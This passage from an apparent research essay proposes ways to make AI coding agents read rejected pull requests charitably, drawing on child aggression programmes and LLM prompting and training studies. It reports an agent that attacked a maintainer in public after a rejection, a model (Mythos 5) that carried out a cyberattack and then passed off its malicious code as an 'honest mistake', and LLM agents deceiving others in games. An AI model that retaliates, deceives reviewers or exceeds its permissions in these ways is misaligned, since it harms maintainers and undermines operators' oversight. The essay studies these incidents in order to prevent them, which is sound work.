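In the first trial, researchers randomly assigned 108 African-American boys in elementary school to BrainPower, an unrelated course or no course. Only the BrainPower boys attributed less hostility afterwards, reported less anger and approved less of retaliation. Within a month of the course, the boys also worked with a partner on a puzzle that was rigged so that they failed. Aggressive boys who had taken BrainPower were less likely than the others to think that the partner had made them fail on purpose. Their teachers, who didn't know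 which course each boy had taken, also rated them as less aggressive. School disciplinary records didn't change, but they also covered offences such as truancy.

A larger trial with 384 boys had less clear results. Aggressive boys who took the course still attributed less hostility a year later, but teachers' ratings of self-control didn't differ significantly between the groups. Hudley and colleagues then counted how many boys had moved closer to the normal range, and found 43% after BrainPower, 21% after the unrelated course and 18% with no course. A year later, 28% of the improved BrainPower boys had slipped back, compared with half of the improved boys in the other groups. That would leave about 31% still improved after BrainPower and around 10% in the comparison groups. This is encouraging, but the researchers who designed the programme also evaluated it, and the favourable count came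 after the main comparison of teachers' ratings had found no significant difference.

Shorter computer exercises have done worse. In *CBM-I Training and Its Effect on Interpretations of Intent* (AlMoghrabi, Franken and colleagues, 2021), students looked at 40 pictures in which one person harms another, for example by hitting her with a ball. They practiced charitable interpretations by filling in the missing letter in a sentence such as "It was accident_l" and then answering a question about it. The 40 students who did this training interpreted new pictures more charitably than 40 who did a neutral version, but they weren't less aggressive on questionnaires and didn't see faces as friendlier.

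A 2024 meta-analysis by AlMoghrabi and colleagues found the same pattern across 16 randomised studies of this kind of training, with 1,449 participants. Training reduced hostile interpretations by 0.62 standard deviations, but only on tests that resembled the training. It reduced self-reported aggression by 0.28 standard deviations, though participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear. On other measures of aggression, the effect fell to zero once the researchers excluded one study with an unusually large result. The trial *Interpretation bias modification for hostility* (2021) found less aggressive behaviour but no change in self-reported aggression, so it is still unclear whether training reduces aggressive behaviour.

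BrainPower may have done better because it taught children to look for evidence and choose a response, not just to prefer one answer. Nobody has tested that explanation directly. The meta-analysis also points to a risk in evaluating agents, because a model trained on stories about closed pull requests could learn to interpret such stories charitably but behave just as before when a maintainer closes a real pull request.

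### Giving a model the missing context

Developers can change a model's interpretations without training it by adding to the prompt. *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics* tested this on tweets about natural disasters. In one task, the model classified each tweet as a request for help or an offer of it. A tweet during a California wildfire addressed "Anyone with #Horses that need #shelter" and gave a link. Llama 3 first classified it as a request for help, although the writer was pointing horse owners to a shelter.

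The method adds a step before the model reasons about the answer. The model first writes down what the person was trying to achieve, and the researchers put that sentence into the next prompt as a hint. For a different task, sorting tweets by topic, the hint is a summary of the situation. The researchers compared this with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and with asking the model to remove bias from its own answer. The scores below combine accuracy across both kinds of tweet, with a maximum of 100, for two wildfires:

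| Model | Asked to remove bias | Given the writer's likely goal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 79.6 and 82.4 | 88.7 and 86.2 |
| Mistral (7B) | 74.0 and 79.2 | 81.8 and 87.4 |
| Gemma (7B) | 76.7 and 80.8 | 83.8 and 86.2 |

Llama 3 did slightly worse when asked to remove bias than with ordinary reasoning, which scored 80.8 and 82.5. The hint helped less when models sorted English tweets by topic. Mistral, for example, rose from 81.0 to 82.8 on tweets about one flood and from 83.6 to 84.8 on tweets about another. In other languages, the hint method beat both alternatives in eight of twelve comparisons.

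Similarly, Gu and colleagues found that putting a model's own answer about what a character knew into the next prompt helped far more than a general reminder to consider people's mental states. An instruction such as "be charitable" may therefore do little for a rejected agent. Asking it to first write down what the maintainer was probably trying to achieve, and then interpret the closure, could do more.

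This extension is untested. The tweets were about disasters, the models are now old, and none of the tasks involved hostility or rejection. The hint also helps only if it is accurate. Human checkers found that 98% of the goals and summaries in a sample were consistent with the tweets, but a tweet usually contains clues about its purpose that a message like "Closing." lacks. The matplotlib agent also wrote down what it thought the maintainer wanted, which was to protect a "little fiefdom". It would be safer to prompt the agent for several possible goals and the evidence for each.

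### Training a less retaliatory character

An operator can delete a de-escalation instruction from a prompt, so a lasting solution may require changing the model itself. Developers do this partly through character training, which teaches a model to respond with certain traits. Some also publish documents describing the conduct they want, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. To find out whether a model behaves as intended, researchers still have to refuse it something and watch whether it stays calm.

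Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, tested training a model not to retaliate in a version of the prisoner's dilemma for two teams of five. Before each of ten rounds, team members argue about what to do and then vote. The researchers had a larger model, Kimi-K2, play 10,000 games against nine kinds of opponent. They kept the examples in which it cooperated and cited the common good as its reason, whatever the other team had done, and discarded any that relied on retaliation. They then fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-14B on the remaining examples.

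Teams of five untrained Qwen agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. Replacing one member with a trained agent raised this to 62.2%. Much of the increase came from the trained agent's arguments, since the team cooperated 38% of the time when that agent could announce its vote but not give reasons.

The training also carried over to another game, in which 100 agents must trade sugar and spice to survive. Although the researchers told every agent to be exploitative, trained agents completed 91.5% of their trades, compared with 21.6% for untrained agents, and 85% of trained agents avoided starvation, compared with 13% of untrained ones. This suggests that training can still work despite a hostile instruction, which would matter for agents with a combative persona file. But the agents started with no reason to feel wronged, and the study measured cooperation, not how they judged one another's motives.

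This training method rewards cooperation regardless of what the other side does, so a model trained this way to handle rejection could learn to be agreeable without paying attention to the evidence, much as LLaMA2-70B apparently did on Strachan's faux pas test. Hudley and colleagues avoided this problem in their lessons for children, writing that "our goal is not to teach that all behavior is benign".

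A de-escalation dataset built on the same principle would include closures with ordinary reasons, closures with no reason and some that really are hostile. Training would reward the agent for giving a probability of hostility that fits the evidence, and separately for acting well. The agent should be able to recognise an insult without starting a fight. Developers would also need to check that other training, such as training to resist adversaries, doesn't undo the effect.

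### A proposed response to "Not accepting this"

The following proposed procedure combines ideas from this research, but nobody has tested it as a whole. In a hypothetical case, an agent submits a fix for a date-handling bug to a public project, and its code passes the tests. The next day a maintainer closes the request with the comment "Not accepting this."

The agent starts by listing possible reasons and where it could find evidence for each:

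| Possible reason | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Someone has already fixed the bug | Other open and recently merged requests |
| The project doesn't want this change | The discussion under the issue |
| The code has a problem the tests missed | The style guide and comments on similar requests |
| The project limits AI contributions or reserves this task for someone else | The contributor guide and the issue's labels |
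| The maintainer has no time to review it | How many other requests are waiting or closed that day |
| The maintainer is hostile to AI or to this agent | What the maintainer has actually written |

The list of possible explanations has to include hostility, or the agent couldn't recognise it. But the agent doesn't have to decide which explanation is right. If the contributor guide bars AI-written code, the agent knows its code won't be accepted and leaves, whatever the maintainer feels about AI. Li's three-step prompt, which makes a model question its first explanation for a failure, could help if the agent seems too sure that its code was fine.

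If the project's pages don't explain the closure, the agent may ask one question, and only if the answer would change what it does next. It could write: "Thanks for looking at this. Is the problem with the approach, or is the change out of scope? If it's out of scope, I'll leave it there." The message gives the maintainer two easy answers and makes clear that the agent won't argue. If the maintainer doesn't answer within a week, the agent treats the closure as final.

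Limiting agents to one question protects maintainers' time. If projects rejected a fifth of the roughly 930,000 agent requests in Nakashima's collection and gave no reason for 69% of those rejections, agents that always asked would post about 128,000 questions. Maintainers would spend more than 2,000 hours reading and answering them, at a minute each. The agent should therefore look for the reason itself before asking.

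When a maintainer answers, the agent accepts the answer, even if it is only "We don't want this" and the agent still thinks its patch is good. It can keep the code, tell its operator why the patch might be worth maintaining separately, or choose another bug. It doesn't resubmit the same change under a new title or look for a maintainer who might overrule the first one.

The agent then records only what happened: "Closed on 3 March with 'Not accepting this.' Guide doesn't mention AI. Asked once, no reply." Unlike a note like "hostile maintainer", this gives the agent evidence it can reconsider later.

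The agent must get its operator's explicit approval before publishing anything about an identifiable person. This applies to blog posts, social media and GitHub comments. It covers praise as well as criticism, so that the agent doesn't have to decide whether a post counts as an attack. Silence doesn't count as approval, and neither does a standing instruction such as "you respond, dont ask me", which the matplotlib agent's operator gave.

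This last rule should be a direct prohibition, because a direct order was the only thing that stopped Mythos 5's cyberattack in most of the UK AI Security Institute's replays. Even that order sometimes failed, so withholding the blog's password until the operator has read the draft would be a stricter safeguard.

An experiment could show which parts of the procedure matter. One group of agents would get the whole procedure, a second only the list of motives, a third only the ban on publishing, and a fourth none of it. Each group would face friendly, unexplained and hostile closures. The ban alone would probably prevent most of the harm to maintainers, but an agent might still avoid them, nag them or misjudge them in its notes. The list of motives is meant to prevent those problems, but it might not.

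### What maintainers can do

Maintainers can make misreadings less likely by stating the rule and the reason when they close a request. A reply such as "We keep this label for new contributors, see the guide" takes a few seconds to write, or one click if saved. Dodge's puzzle experiment suggests this could help, since no boy retaliated when he heard that the damage was an accident.

It can also help if the maintainer mentions in the closing note what the contributor could do next, such as working on issues without that label. This makes it clear that the maintainer is turning down one request and not the contributor altogether. Similarly, Gemma's agents recovered more often in the noisy games when they could tell each other their plans.

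Gooding (2026) reports in *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration* that projects including Rust, Godot and curl are tightening their rules as AI-generated code puts more strain on maintainers. Agents should therefore reread a project's guide before each contribution, because the rules may have changed. Projects could also require every agent account to name a contact who can answer for it. Maintainers could then write to that person when an agent won't accept a decision, instead of arguing with the agent.

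Explaining a rejection doesn't guarantee that an agent will respond calmly. Shambaugh politely explained his to the matplotlib agent, and it attacked him anyway. Maintainers are also mostly volunteers who didn't ask for these contributions, so the people who build and run agents bear the main responsibility for preventing attacks. Agents will get many rejections without an explanation, so they have to be able to handle them calmly.

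### Does charity make agents easy to exploit?

Someone who knows that a charitable agent looks for innocent explanations can supply one each time they take advantage of it. The payoffs above show the danger, since a player who forgives two thirds of defections loses heavily to someone who always defects.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues found the same problem with language models. Agents instructed to deceive broke 84% of their promises to cooperate. In the two-player game, deception eventually backfired because the other player stopped cooperating. In a four-player game, where everyone could harvest a shared resource but some had to look after it, the group could not exclude a deceiver. Messages had helped honest players make peace, but here they helped the deceiver keep exploiting the others. With one deceptive agent among three ordinary ones, allowing messages raised the deceiver's earnings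 from 3.92 to 7.87 points a round and lowered each ordinary agent's from 2.03 to 1.21.

Charitable interpretations did the most damage when the agents couldn't withdraw. A coding agent usually can, since it can stop contributing to a project at any time. More importantly, an agent can interpret someone's motives charitably and still set strict limits on what it will do in response.

Suppose a maintainer offers to reopen a request if the agent posts its access token, a password that lets programs act on its account. The maintainer may only want to reproduce a bug and not realise what the token can do. The agent can believe this and still refuse, because publishing the token would be dangerous even if the maintainer is honest. It can refuse without accusing the maintainer of anything, since it would refuse anyone who asked.

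BrainPower also combines a benign first assumption with fixed rules for danger. Children learn to treat a spilled drink as an accident at first, but to find an adult immediately if someone threatens them. The equivalent rule for an agent would be to contact its operator immediately.

Maintainers need the same combination when they deal with agents. When a reviewer found problems in its malicious code, Mythos 5 called the code an "honest mistake", the explanation a charitable reader would hope for. Reviewing the next version as carefully as the last protects the project whether or not the explanation is true. General suspicion would be a poor substitute because, as Anthropic concluded, it replaces one kind of error with another.

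The objection still partly holds for exploitation that never crosses a fixed limit. For example, a maintainer might close an agent's requests without comment and then add the same fixes under their own name. Any one case could be a coincidence or a fix that was already under way. An agent that considers each closure separately will find an innocent explanation every time and never notice the pattern.

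The agent can fix this by recording events and looking at them together. Five separate copied fixes are much stronger evidence than one, while rereading the same note five times adds little. The agent still doesn't need to accuse anyone. It can stop sending patches to that project and give its operator the five closed patches and the matching commits, and the operator can ask the project about credit.
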